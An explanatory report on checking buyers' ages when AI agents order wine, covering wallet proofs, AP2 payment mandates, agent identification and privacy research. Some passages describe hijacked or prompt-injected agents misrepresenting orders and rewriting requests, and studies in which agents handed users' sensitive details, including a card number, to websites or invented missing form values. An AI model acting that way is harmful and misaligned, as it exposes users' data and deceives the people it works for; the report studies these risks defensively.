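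How easily an agent could unlock a wallet depends on the wallet's design. An agent that controls a phone's screen can type a PIN it knows. Some wallets keep their keys on a remote server, where software might unlock them without using the phone. A fingerprint check requires a finger, but many phones accept the PIN if the check fails, which leaves the wallet only as secure as the PIN.

Aravind proposes a marker in the signed record that states whether a human or an agent operated the wallet. It is only for record-keeping, and systems that decide whether to allow a transaction must ignore it. The marker could help a shop reconstruct a disputed order, but it would do little against Tom, because a dishonest agent can leave it out. Aravind warns sellers not to assume a human was present because the marker is missing.

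### How a wallet stops someone from reusing a proof

Now suppose that Ella orders wine for herself. Her agent has filled a basket in the browser on her laptop, and the age check comes next. The shop's page can reach the wallet on her phone through the Digital Credentials API, a browser feature that the web standards body W3C is still drafting in *Digital Credentials* (Caceres, Cappalli and Yosef, 2026). The API can carry OpenID messages:

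1. The shop generates a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before, and stores it with Ella's order.
2. The page asks the browser for proof of "over 18" and includes the challenge. The browser accepts the request only within a few seconds of a click or key press on the page, and each click allows only one request.
3. The browser works out for itself which website is asking, without relying on what the page claims, and shows Ella the address. She chooses a credential or cancels.
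4. The wallet checks that the person using it is Ella, and she agrees to share the proof.
5. The wallet signs a response that includes the challenge and names the shop as the recipient.
6. The shop checks the issuer's signature, the phone's signature, the challenge and the recipient. It also checks that the response answers the question it asked, because it doesn't control the wallet.

If someone steals the response and sends it to another wine shop, it will name the wrong recipient. It also won't work for Tom's order at the same shop next week, because the shop will have generated a new challenge that the old response doesn't match.

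Requiring Ella's approval also prevents websites from quietly searching her wallet. A page gets the same error whether she refuses or has no suitable credential, so a failed request doesn't reveal whether she has a digital ID. An agent that receives this error can't tell which happened either, so it should ask Ella rather than try again.

### Getting Ella to answer Tom's challenge

These steps don't stop Tom if he can get his sister Ella to answer a challenge meant for him. Some shops display their request as a QR code for the customer to scan. Tom's agent opens the checkout, and Tom sends Ella a picture of the code, perhaps saying it's for a concert ticket. When she scans it and approves, her phone signs the right challenge for the right shop, and the shop adds the result to Tom's order.

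Terbu and colleagues describe this kind of attack, called session fixation. The usual defence is to return the customer to the browser where the order began, but this fails when the order and the wallet are on different devices. The Digital Credentials API offers a better defence because the laptop and phone typically use Bluetooth to confirm that they are close together. This stops Tom from tricking a stranger in another city, but Ella is in the next bedroom and may well be within Bluetooth range.

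A wallet that showed Ella what she was approving would help more. The OpenID standard lets a shop include details of the transaction, which the wallet signs together with the proof. *Types of Binding*, from the German interior ministry's guide for wallet developers, gives the example of a user who agrees to share their age to complete one €50 payment. If Ella's phone displayed "two bottles of Rioja, £24", she would know that the request wasn't for a concert ticket.

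This feature is optional, and the standard leaves others to define the format of the details. A wallet that doesn't support it must reject the whole request, so a shop that relies on it will turn away some customers. It also doesn't stop Ella from helping her brother on purpose.

### What the standards say about agents

The W3C draft of 30 November 2026 doesn't mention AI agents, and its term "user agent" means the browser. The draft includes a simulated wallet that answers requests without a person, but this is for automated tests and returns a response supplied by the tester. Aravind checked version 1.0 of the OpenID standard, the draft of version 1.1 and the main credential formats, and found no field that records who operated the wallet.

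An agent that controls the browser can click on the page, and its click may meet the API's requirement for a user click, so the API can't guarantee that a person started the request. But the browser or operating system controls the approval screen, not the page. If the wallet is on a separate phone, an agent on the laptop can't approve the request. A user who runs the agent and the wallet on one device has less protection.

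Some agents run as browser extensions, and Caceres and colleagues point out that an extension can rewrite an unsigned request before it leaves the page. A hijacked agent could therefore ask for Ella's full birth date instead of proof that she is over 18, or have the answer encrypted for someone other than the shop. Shops can guard against this by signing requests on their own servers, but only if the wallet recognises the shop's key and refuses unsigned requests.

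### Asking the user's own wallet

A wine shop that takes orders from agents could arrange the age check in three ways. In the simplest, described above, the shop sends its request to the user's wallet and the agent waits. The shop learns that the user is over 18, and the agent needs only confirmation that the order can continue. The user must be available for a few seconds, so if the agent places the order at night, the shop can hold the basket and issue a new challenge in the morning.

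People who know the user's PIN, or can persuade the user to approve a request, are best placed to misuse this design. An agent that sends too many requests is also a risk. If it tries six shops and sends a request for each, the user will soon stop reading them and may send a proof to a shop they never meant to use.

### Letting the agent carry a proof

Some users won't want the interruption. In the second design, the agent holds a short-lived proof and uses it without going back to the user. Buchner and Louie, in *x401*, a draft protocol from the company Proof, describe how this could work. Applied to the wine order, the steps are:

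1. The agent tries to place the order. The shop's server replies that it needs proof of age and sends a challenge.
2. The agent puts the challenge into its own request to the user's wallet, naming itself as the recipient.
3. The user approves, and the wallet sends the proof to the agent.
4. The agent forwards the proof to the shop, which checks that the challenge is its own and that the proof names the agent now contacting it.
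5. The shop can then issue a token, a temporary pass that the agent uses in place of the proof.

In the draft's example of a bank account application, the token lasts 300 seconds. The shop can limit the token to a particular action, so a careful wine shop would issue one that works for a single order. The shop also has to check that the agent using the token is the one that received it, because otherwise anyone who copies the token can use it.

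When the agent is named as the recipient, Ella's phone may show only the name of the agent's platform before she approves, instead of the wine shop's address as in the first design. The challenge in the draft's example contains the seller's web address in encoded form, but a wallet that treats challenges as random numbers won't display it. A hijacked agent could therefore ask for her approval during a wine order and forward the proof to a vape shop.

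The platform also learns more than in the first design. It receives the proof, including any birth date or name the proof discloses, and it knows which shop asked for it.

The user must be present when the wallet creates the proof, but not when the agent uses the token. The risk is small if the token lasts five minutes. But for a monthly wine order, users would want a token that lasts for months, and anyone who can speak to the agent during that time could buy wine on Ella's proof. A shop in England would also struggle to show that the proof related to the person presenting it.

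### Checking at the door

In the third design, the agent orders without any proof, and the driver checks the age of whoever takes the parcel. The agent and its platform learn nothing about anyone's age. The driver may learn more than necessary, since a physical ID card shows a name and a full birth date. A digital proof that sent only "over 18" and a photo to the driver's device would reveal less. The user can be out as long as another adult is home to take the parcel.

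This check secures only the link between buyer and recipient. Tom could place the order, and Ella could take the bottles at the door and hand them to him. Drivers can also skip the check or get it wrong. In England, a check at the door alone comes too late, because the sale has already taken place at the warehouse.

For wine, the first design followed by the third works best. Tom might get past the wallet with Ella's PIN, but he would still have to get past the driver. If Ella willingly helped him, he would get past both, just as he could get wine by having her buy it in a shop. The second design is better suited to cases where a mistake does little harm, such as a student discount.

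### Proposals for delegated credentials

Some researchers want a general way for people to give agents limited authority. In *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026), the user signs a "Delegation Grant", separate from any credential, that says what the agent may do. The seller then evaluates everything together:

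Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → true or false

C stands for the credentials, such as Ella's proof of age, and π for the proof that the sender controls the right keys. Δ is the chain of grants, which might run from Ella to her agent and then to a second agent. P is the seller's policy, and S shows whether anyone has revoked a credential or grant. The result is true only if every part is valid. Authority can shrink along the chain but not grow, so an agent with permission to spend £30 can't authorise another to spend £50.

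Keeping grants separate from credentials is sound, because Ella, who is nineteen, can delegate a wine order but not her age. This doesn't solve the sibling problem, though, because Ella's credential, keys and grant are all still valid if Tom is giving the instructions.

Saavedra Martinez describes this framework as conceptual. The IETF draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) combines existing techniques to give agents short-lived keys and permission for specific operations without showing them the user's own access tokens. It covers access to online services rather than proof of age.

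*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent its own identifier and credentials and requires it to answer a challenge about its current state, such as its workload. In tests with many agents at once on Sepolia, a trial version of the Ethereum blockchain, delays stayed within seconds and fees below one dollar. The system authenticates the agent, so a shop could know which agent was ordering without knowing the customer's age. A wine shop would learn more from a test of how often people can use a proof that belongs to someone else in their household than from these tests of speed and cost.

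### Strong binding without a trail

The best way to stop Tom from passing as Ella is to check for her face, but her face also identifies her. If two shops each receive her photo, they can match their records, even if her wallet disguises the signatures well.

If the face comparison takes place on Ella's phone, and the phone sends the shop only a signed proof of age, the shop never receives her facial data. If each copy of the credential also has a new key and is used only once, the system can provide both strong binding and unlinkability, as long as the shop trusts the phone.

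A phone's fingerprint reader confirms only that the finger is one of those registered on the phone, and some families register more than one person's. Comparing the buyer's face with the reference image from enrolment is stricter, because Tom can't add his own face to that image. But if the provider makes the comparison on its server, it handles Ella's face data each time she buys wine and learns when she buys it, though not necessarily where.

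Unlinkability also makes sharing harder to detect. If Ella lends her proof to ten of Tom's friends, they look like unrelated adults to the shops. Where issuers hand out single-use proofs in batches of thirty, the batch size limits how many she can lend. A zero-knowledge system may not have that limit, since a wallet can create many proofs from one credential.

Biometric checks also exclude some people. Caceres and colleagues recommend that authentication not depend solely on a physical characteristic that some users can't provide. A PIN is the obvious alternative, but Ella can tell hers to her brother. A shop could accept a PIN from customers who need it and have the driver check ID when delivering those orders.

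Unlinkability matters less for a home delivery, where the shop already has the customer's name and address, so it is reasonable to give some of it up and have the wallet provider run a live face comparison to stop Tom. The shop needs only the result, not the photograph. The same check would be harder to justify on a website where visitors expect to be anonymous if the provider could see each visit.

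## What a user's authorisation of an agent proves

Sixteen-year-old Tom has his own phone, bank account and debit card. His agent fills a basket with two bottles of wine. Tom reads the order and approves it with his fingerprint, and his phone signs a mandate, a record of what he has allowed the agent to buy and pay. The mandate is valid because Tom wanted this wine from this shop at this price and nobody altered his instructions, but the shop is still not allowed to sell him the wine because he is under age.

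Authorising an agent to buy something doesn't make the user eligible to buy it. A shop learns nothing about the user's age from a record of that permission, however good the record is. But a shop that takes orders from software can use the record to check that a customer authorised the order and what that customer agreed to.

### Five roles in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open design for such records, in September 2025. It covers authorisation and relies on another protocol, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol, for the catalogue and checkout. The current version, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has five roles. In an order by nineteen-year-old Ella, they would be:

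| Role | In the wine order | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Ella's AI agent | Finds the wine, fills the basket and completes the purchase |
| Trusted surface | A confirmation screen on her phone | Gets her informed consent before signing |
| Credential provider | The payment wallet that holds her card | Checks that the agent may use the card for this purchase |
| Merchant | The wine shop | Checks that the agent may buy these items |
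| Merchant payment processor | The firm that handles the shop's card payments | Checks that the payment is authorised for this order |

The "credentials" in this table are for payment, and none of the five roles has to check the buyer's age.

The shopping agent normally runs on a language model, and the shop and both payment roles may use one too. The trusted surface must use ordinary, predictable code, not a language model, to display the order and collect the approval, because AP2 treats any agent as a potential attacker. Otherwise, an agent that had followed an instruction hidden on a web page could describe a £24 order to Ella and get her to sign one for £240. Ordinary code must also check the mandates.

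One company can play several or all of the five roles. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to sign a mandate. In the first, the user has a credential from an outside issuer, and a wallet signs with it. In the second, the company that provides the agent runs the trusted surface and signs with its own key. The second is simpler because the user needs no credential, but each shop has to decide which companies to trust. With this method, the signature shows only that the company vouches for Ella's approval.

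### Two mandates for one basket

AP2 divides the user's authorisation into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and, where needed, the card network. Because the mandates are separate, the card network doesn't have to learn what the user is buying.

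A hash, or digest, links the two mandates. The shop signs a basket listing the items and prices, and both mandates contain the hash of that signed basket. Suppose the hash is 9c4e. If someone swaps the Rioja for champagne, the new basket's hash might be 17b0, which matches neither mandate.

AP2 also requires the shop's signature to contain randomness, which works like the salt in a credential and stops the card network from guessing what Ella bought.

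Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one particular basket or payment. An open mandate sets limits, called constraints, within which a named agent may later complete a purchase by itself.

### When Ella approves the order herself

Suppose Ella's agent has found two bottles of Rioja for £24 in total:

1. The shop signs the basket and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
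3. The trusted surface shows Ella the order. She approves with her fingerprint, and it signs the closed mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the hash with its current basket.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to the same basket and takes the payment.
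7. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the price rises to £26 after Ella approves, the hash no longer matches and the shop must reject the mandate. AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout can often replace this procedure, because the user approves the final basket anyway. Mandates are more useful when the user is not present at checkout.

### When Ella is away

On Monday, Ella tells her agent to buy two bottles of a particular Rioja from one shop if the total falls to £40 or less by Friday. She approves two open mandates with these invented values:

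| Limit | Where it goes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | `checkout.line_items` | Two bottles of the chosen Rioja |
| Seller | `checkout.allowed_merchants` | One wine shop |
| Price | `payment.amount_range` | At most 4,000 pence |
| Payee | `payment.allowed_payees` | The same wine shop |
| Link between the mandates | `payment.reference` | The hash of the open checkout mandate |
| Expiry | `exp`, in both mandates | The end of Friday |
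| Agent | `cnf`, in both mandates | The public key of Ella's agent |

On Wednesday, the total falls to £34. The agent fills a basket, the shop signs it, and the agent signs closed mandates with its own key. It sends these with the open mandates that Ella approved. The shop checks the items and seller, and the credential provider checks the payee and amount.

Every item in the basket must match one that Ella allowed, so a third bottle or a corkscrew would break the rule on items. Her £40 limit includes delivery, so the payment would exceed it if the wine cost £38 and delivery £5. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum in pence or cents, but one of its examples writes it as 100.50 dollars. A developer who followed that example could read Ella's limit of 4000 pence as £4,000.

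The £40 limit applies to each payment, so two separate £34 orders would each satisfy it. AP2 tells the agent not to reuse an open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt was rejected. It also recommends that ordinary code, rather than the language model, enforce this rule. The credential provider may reject a second attempt but doesn't have to. For a user who wants a monthly case of wine, AP2 has separate constraints on how often the agent may buy and how much it may spend in total.

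If Ella had allowed five wines, the agent would reveal only the one it bought, using the same selective disclosure that hides a birth date in a credential.

Tom could sign the same mandates, and every check would still pass.

### What an age constraint would need

AP2 defines ten constraints, and none of them covers age. The checkout mandate has two, for allowed sellers and items. The payment mandate has eight: payees, payment instruments, payment initiation services, amount, budget, frequency, execution date and the link to the checkout mandate. This design is reasonable because the constraints are limits that a user places on an agent, and users don't set the legal minimum age for a sale.

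Developers can add constraints if they specify three things. An age constraint might look like this:

| AP2 requires | Possible age constraint |
|---|---|
| A unique type | `com.example.age_proof` |
| A schema that says which fields the agent can withhold | Whose age counts (the buyer's), the minimum age (18), and a list of accepted issuers from which the agent reveals only the one it needs |
| An evaluation rule | Pass only if an accepted issuer signed the proof, it shows the minimum age, it was made for this basket, and it belongs to the person who approved the mandate |

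The last condition is the hardest to check because a payment credential and a proof of age normally use different keys, and a privacy-preserving proof is designed to hide anything that would link it to other records. A wallet could reduce the problem by having the user approve the mandate and the proof of age together.

Under AP2, a shop that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed, and can return an `unresolved_constraint` error that brings the user back to approve the purchase directly. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, however, an eligibility claim that the shop doesn't recognise must not block the checkout.

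An age constraint protects the shop only if it is in the mandate, and Tom's agent, which drafts the mandate, could leave it out. The shop therefore still has to attach the age check to the wine itself, so Ella has to take part in a purchase she had hoped to leave to the agent.

### What Verifiable Intent adds

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to prove what a user approved. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, explains that AP2 defines how companies communicate a user's authorisation, while Verifiable Intent turns it into evidence that they can check independently. Ella's bank could then confirm what she allowed without relying on the private logs of the company that runs her agent. Verifiable Intent works with AP2 but doesn't depend on it.

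It records the user's limits and shows each company only the parts it needs. It also includes "identity binding", which links the user to a cryptographic key, often one protected by the user's device. This could easily be mistaken for an ID check, but a key on Tom's phone doesn't show how old he is.

### Sites that refuse declared agents

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that AP2's mandates are meant to limit agents that nobody has reason to trust, and that shops that want to deal only with known agents must identify them through the commerce protocol. Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent is mainly meant to show a shop which company's agent is calling.

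The simplest way to identify an agent is to read the name in its User-Agent string, a line of text that web software sends with each request. The software that opens pages for ChatGPT users sends the name ChatGPT-User, but anyone can send the same name.

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, November 2026) measured how websites respond to such names. The researchers started with a list of the 10,000 most popular websites and obtained usable results for 4,705. They requested each page as Chrome, then under other names in random order, and then as Chrome again. A third Chrome request, placed at random among the others, served as a control. The network address and the technical fingerprint of the connection stayed the same throughout. The researchers counted a refusal only if all the Chrome requests succeeded, so sites that were down or blocked their network didn't affect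 the results.

| Name in the request | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Chrome (the control) | 0.2% |
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% |

The result for Firefox shows that sites weren't reacting to just any change of name. Of the refusals for AI names, 98.6% recurred four to five days later. Online shops refused AI agents' names more often than average, on 29.3% of sites. Travel sites refused them on 36.9%, though the sample had only 83 such sites.

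Sites refused the researchers' imitation of Googlebot as often as their imitations of AI agents, though most sites want Google to list them. The refusals therefore don't show that a fifth of websites don't want AI agents. To test whether sites were rejecting impostors, Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's real page fetcher request 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to the imitation. The real fetcher uses the same name but connects from an address that Anthropic publishes. It received 77% of the pages and declined to fetch another 14%. Sites blocked only 2%.

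Honest identification therefore does little harm to a large company that publishes its addresses, but it puts a small developer whose agent can't prove its name at a serious disadvantage. When the researchers' basic web client called itself Chrome, it avoided 61% of the refusals it had received under AI names. A wine shop that turns away agents that identify themselves gives their developers a reason to disguise them. If the disguise works, the shop may not realise that it should send the age check to the user's phone, where the agent can't answer it.

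The study is a limited guide to shopping because it covered one week in October, tested only one company's real fetcher, and skipped login and cart pages. It leaves checkouts for future work.

### Proving who runs an agent

Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests, which would let any operator prove its identity without owning a block of network addresses. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, applies this idea to shopping. The agent signs its request to a shop, which checks the signature against a public key. The signature is tied to the shop's website and expires quickly, so nobody can copy it and use it elsewhere. The agent can also indicate whether it is browsing or paying, and pass on details that help the shop recognise a returning customer.

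In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International launched an initiative for KYA ("know your agent") checks on agents and the companies that run them. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports that the initiative aims to help card networks and digital wallets recognise trusted agents, while each company keeps its own risk controls. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, writes that it is meant to make payments by agents simpler for agent platforms, marketplaces and service providers.

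Knowing who runs an agent doesn't establish what its user wanted. A well-known company's agent might misread a web page and order twelve bottles for Ella instead of two. The agent would pass a KYA check, but the order would not match her mandate. An agent Ella built at home might fail the KYA check even if it ordered exactly what she asked for.

| | Who runs the agent | What the user approved | The user's age |
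|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandates | Only if the operator signs them | Yes | No |
| Verifiable Intent | Not its main purpose | Yes | No |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes | Only in part | No |
| KYA schemes | Yes | No | No |

The same approved agent can serve both Ella and Tom, unless its platform reliably keeps out minors.

### Standards still in progress

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, which is best known for passkeys, a replacement for passwords. Google says in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the move will keep the protocol independent of any one platform. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent to the alliance.

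Two FIDO working groups are developing the standards. According to the FIDO Alliance, one group, chaired at launch by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, deals with how people delegate actions to agents. Part of its task is to set clear boundaries between actions started by a user and those started by an agent. This could help with digital proof of age, because the English rules require the proof to relate to the person presenting it. The other group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, deals with payments.

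FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in September in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it was still unresolved how to confirm who or what is behind an agent's transaction.

EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for the card industry, has also released a draft framework for payments by agents and asked for feedback. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give companies involved in a card payment access to information about what the customer authorised.

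NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 on identifying AI agents and controlling what they may do, mainly within organisations. The paper proposes a project and asks for comments, so shops can't yet treat it as a standard.

Shops may have to support several protocols. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one. If each protocol handled proof of age differently, a small wine shop would have to build and test a separate age check for each one it supported.

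### What the records show in a dispute

Suppose twelve bottles arrive at Ella's house and she complains to her bank. AP2 sets out how to check the records:

1. Verify the checkout mandate, including any constraints.
2. Recalculate the hash of the basket that the shop signed.
3. Check that the payment mandate contains the same hash.
4. Check that each receipt refers to the correct mandate.

If everything matches and the basket lists two bottles, the shop probably packed the order wrongly. If the basket lists twelve but Ella's open mandate allowed only two, the shop should have rejected the order. If Ella approved twelve on the trusted surface, the records support the shop. The receipts show whether the shop accepted the order and whether the payment went through, and include an order number, a payment number and the times.

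The records don't determine who bears the loss. AP2 is meant to give card networks evidence for deciding that, but it doesn't cover the dispute procedure or how long anyone must keep the records.

The evidence also has gaps. If Tom unlocked Ella's phone with her PIN, the mandate would look the same as if she had approved it, even though AP2 calls the evidence "non-repudiable", meaning that the signer can't later deny having signed. If the agent's provider signed the mandate, some of the evidence comes from a company whose agent may have caused the mistake. The mandate also doesn't contain the conversation, so it wouldn't show if Ella had asked for "something for Sunday lunch" and approved the agent's draft of twelve bottles without reading it.

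Mandates and receipts help even less after an underage sale. If trading standards officers asked why the shop sold wine to Tom, it could produce two valid mandates and two receipts. These would show what it sold, when, and for how much, but they wouldn't support its defence because they wouldn't show that it took any steps to find out his age.

A shop could improve the record by completing the age check before it signs the basket and including a reference to the result in the basket. AP2 allows this because it leaves the basket's contents to the commerce protocol. The hash would then cover the reference, so nobody could add it after Tom's purchase came to light. The reference would still be only the shop's statement unless the age-check service had signed the result.

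## How much personal data a check may collect

A wine shop that receives a signed result from an age-check service learns only that the buyer is over 18. A scan of the buyer's driving licence also shows their name, address, photograph and licence number. A cautious shop may still want the scan, because it looks like stronger evidence if an inspector asks about the sale months later.

In the EU, the shop would have to justify collecting the extra data. Three principles in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matter most here. Purpose limitation requires a business to collect data for a specific purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one. Data minimisation limits the business to data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for that purpose, and storage limitation prevents the business from keeping the data longer than the purpose requires.

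The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025) applies these principles to age checks, both for websites and for products with a minimum age. The board brings together the EU's data protection authorities. It has no authority in Britain, but British law has kept the same principles.

The data a check collects must also be "adequate". A tick box collects almost nothing, but it is poor evidence of age, and the board considers a legally required check necessary only if it is effective. A shop should therefore first identify which checks would be effective, then choose the least intrusive.

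### Five questions before collecting anything

A seller, or an agent deciding whether to answer a seller's request, can turn these principles into five questions:

1. Does this transaction require a check? If not, the seller should collect nothing. The board gives the example of a service that checks every user's age even for content that is suitable for everyone, which would fail the test of necessity.
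2. Which fact does the rule depend on? For wine it is the buyer's age, and a name adds nothing to that.
3. Who has to know the fact? The company that runs the agent usually doesn't.
4. Will a yes or no do? The board suggests that a third party could check the user's age and tell the seller only "over" or "under".
5. How long does anyone need a record? "In case it's useful" is not a purpose, so the seller needs a reason and a date for deletion.

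A wine shop would fail the first question if it demanded proof of age before showing its prices or selling a corkscrew. The answer to the fourth question is different for a bank, which must by law record its customer's identity. It can also be different for wine in the few American states that require a birth date on shipping reports.

For an English order of two bottles, the answers differ by party:

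| Party | What it needs | What it doesn't need | Record of the age check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-check service | A verified birth date, and evidence that it belongs to the user | The contents of the basket | None of the underlying data, once it has signed the result |
| Wine shop | "Over 18", plus a name and address for the delivery | A birth date, a document scan or a picture of the user's face | The signed result, for as long as the sale could lead to a prosecution |
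| Agent and its platform | Whether the order can continue | The proof or any document | None |
| Driver | Whether the recipient is old enough | A photo of the recipient's ID | A note that the check took place |
| Payment firms | The user's approval of the payment | Anything about age | None |

The shop gets the user's name for the delivery, not the age check, and purpose limitation requires it to keep the two uses separate. The board adds that an age check should not give a business new ways to identify, locate, profile or track people, so the shop shouldn't use the result to build a marketing list of confirmed adults.

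### A narrower American rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has set similar conditions for a different problem. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires some websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. But a website may have to collect information from a visitor to find out whether the visitor is a child.

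In its February 2026 COPPA policy statement, the FTC said it would not take action against general-audience and mixed-audience sites that collect information only to determine age. To qualify, a site must use the information for nothing else, delete it promptly, tell parents and children what it collects, protect it, and choose a method likely to give reasonably accurate results. It may share the information only with companies that promise in writing to keep it secure, use it for nothing else and delete it promptly.

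The statement doesn't govern wine sales, and the FTC plans to replace it with amendments to the COPPA rule. Its condition on sharing is still a useful model for sellers, but it depends on the website choosing who handles the data. When an agent uploads a licence scan, the agent's platform has already handled it, on terms the shop may never have seen.

### Most people stopped when a site asked for ID

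Sellers also have a commercial reason to ask for less data. *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, by Lin, Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, measured how many adults abandon an age check. Earlier studies had mostly asked people about their attitudes. The researchers invited people to a study of R-rated romantic films, and the 1,635 participants had to prove their age to a firm called AgeGuardian before seeing any clips.

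AgeGuardian was a fake verification service that the researchers built to look real. It assigned each participant at random to one of seven checks. It appeared to upload ID photographs and pictures of faces, but these never left the participant's device. The researchers recorded only clicks and times, and later told participants what the study was really about.

| What the participant had to do | Share who completed it |
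|---|---|
| Tick a box | 99% |
| Give an email address, from which the service would estimate age using outside databases | 86% |
| Let software estimate their age from their face | 51% |
| Photograph a government ID, with a promise to use the data only for the age check and delete identifying information afterwards | 27% |
| Photograph a government ID, with a promise to use the data only for the age check | 24% |
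| Photograph a government ID, with no promise | 23% |
| Photograph a government ID and pass a liveness check, which tests that a real person is at the camera | 18% |

The promises made no statistically significant difference. Each group had a little over 225 people, so by a rough calculation the fuller promise could have lowered the completion rate by as much as four percentage points or raised it by as much as twelve. Even a twelve-point gain would leave the ID check's completion rate well below the face scan's. A shop that wants more customers to finish should therefore change what it asks for, because adding a promise probably won't be enough.

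Early analysis of a follow-up survey of 884 people found worries about surveillance and security, reluctance to give sensitive information to unfamiliar companies, and confusion about who was collecting it. A company's promise to delete an ID does little to reassure someone who doesn't know the company and can't check whether it deleted the ID.

A check that many people complete may still not be private, though. The email check works by looking up the address in databases that other companies have compiled. People may have accepted it because it seemed to ask for very little and they couldn't see how much information it used.

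### Would wine buyers leave too?

The percentages may not apply to alcohol sales. Someone who abandoned AgeGuardian lost only the chance to watch some film clips for a study, whereas a wine buyer who abandons a check gives up bottles they have already chosen. Adults are used to showing ID for alcohol and may find it less embarrassing to have their name linked to wine than to sexual material. The researchers also recruited partly through an advertising network for adult websites, whose visitors may be unusually careful about revealing their identity.

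Other differences suggest the opposite. A wine buyer who dislikes the check can walk to a supermarket. Participants also knew they were in a research study, which may have made them more trusting than they would be with an unknown shop. But the consent form said the researchers had misrepresented part of the study, and some participants may have guessed which part.

In a pilot with 99 people in a gambling setting, participants avoided ID checks in much the same way, so the reluctance isn't limited to films. The ranking of the methods is more likely than the exact figures to hold for wine. The experiment didn't test proofs from a digital wallet, which the researchers suggest for future work, so it doesn't show whether wallets would do better than ID photographs.

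In the experiment, about three-quarters of people refused to photograph their ID. An agent that finds a scan of that ID in the user's email could attach it in seconds, and a user who would have hesitated may never see the request.

### Eight agents and a pair of shoes

Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, tested what personal information commercial agents give to websites that request it. They invented a user called Sarah and made her details available to eight agents, for example in an earlier chat message or a connected email account. They then asked each agent to find the cheapest shoes on a test site. One page showed the price but offered a discount in exchange for personal information. Another hid the price until the visitor supplied that information.

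Three agents passed on details from an earlier conversation. Claude for Chrome gave Sarah's age and postcode, and only when the page hid the price. Claude Computer Use and Browserbase's Director gave her email address, login details, age, gender, sexual orientation and race, even when the price was visible. Director also gave her credit card number, and Claude Computer Use would have done so too if a safety override had not stopped it.

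Agents that kept Sarah's details private mostly typed a placeholder, such as test@example.com, or reported that they couldn't see the price. An agent has to recognise whether the seller has a legitimate reason to ask, because a placeholder is acceptable when a shoe shop asks for details it doesn't need, but not when a wine shop needs a birth date.

The researchers counted 30 privacy problems, at least two for each agent, though many, such as missing warnings about phishing sites, had nothing to do with personal details. They ran the tests in 2025, and some of the companies have since changed their products. Seven of the eight agents worked only with models on a company's servers. When one of these agents reads a document, such as a passport scan to find a birth date, the document's contents leave the user's computer even if the shop never receives them.

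### How a missing field leads to a leak

*GapLeak* traces how an agent ends up disclosing information that its user never offered. Suppose a user wants to return a purchase and tells the agent the item, the date and the reason. The shop's form also asks for an order number:

1. The agent can't find the number in what the user supplied, so it searches the user's account, where it also sees payment details and the names of family members.
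2. Everything it reads there stays in its working memory.
3. The form has optional boxes, with a note that extra detail may save a follow-up. The agent fills them with what it has just read.

The website gives no hidden instructions and doesn't hack anything. It only needs to ask for one fact too many.

The researchers built simulated websites for four tasks: applying for a job, returning a purchase, booking travel and completing a medical form. They tested three agent frameworks (BrowserUse, DoBrowser and Agent-E) and six main models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, running each combination ten times. On websites designed to encourage disclosure, the average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%.

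The 37% figure combines two scores for completed tasks, and is not the share of runs in which agents leaked something. One score measures how much of the user's own sensitive information the agent submitted, with more weight on the more sensitive kinds, and averaged 36.2%. The other measures how many details about other people it submitted, and averaged 38.6%.

Travel bookings were especially bad for other people's privacy. With DoBrowser, the second score reached 96.3%. In a separate test without the encouraging notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored 82% on an ordinary travel form. An agent booking a flat for three friends could easily do the same with the passport scans in its user's inbox.

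Some agents made up the missing fact instead. In the job application, three models guessed an email address in every run, which leaked nothing but made the application fail.

### A last check before the form goes out

Telling agents which sources they could use helped only a little. With explicit restrictions, the share of runs that succeeded without any unauthorised disclosure rose from 10.3% to 23.3%, but agents completed fewer than a third of the tasks.

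A check just before submission worked much better. A second model compared each field with the information the user had supplied for the task and cleared any optional field it couldn't trace to that information. This cut the score for the user's own data from 32.4% to 1.2% and the score for other people's data from 43.9% to 1.4%. Agents completed as many tasks as before.

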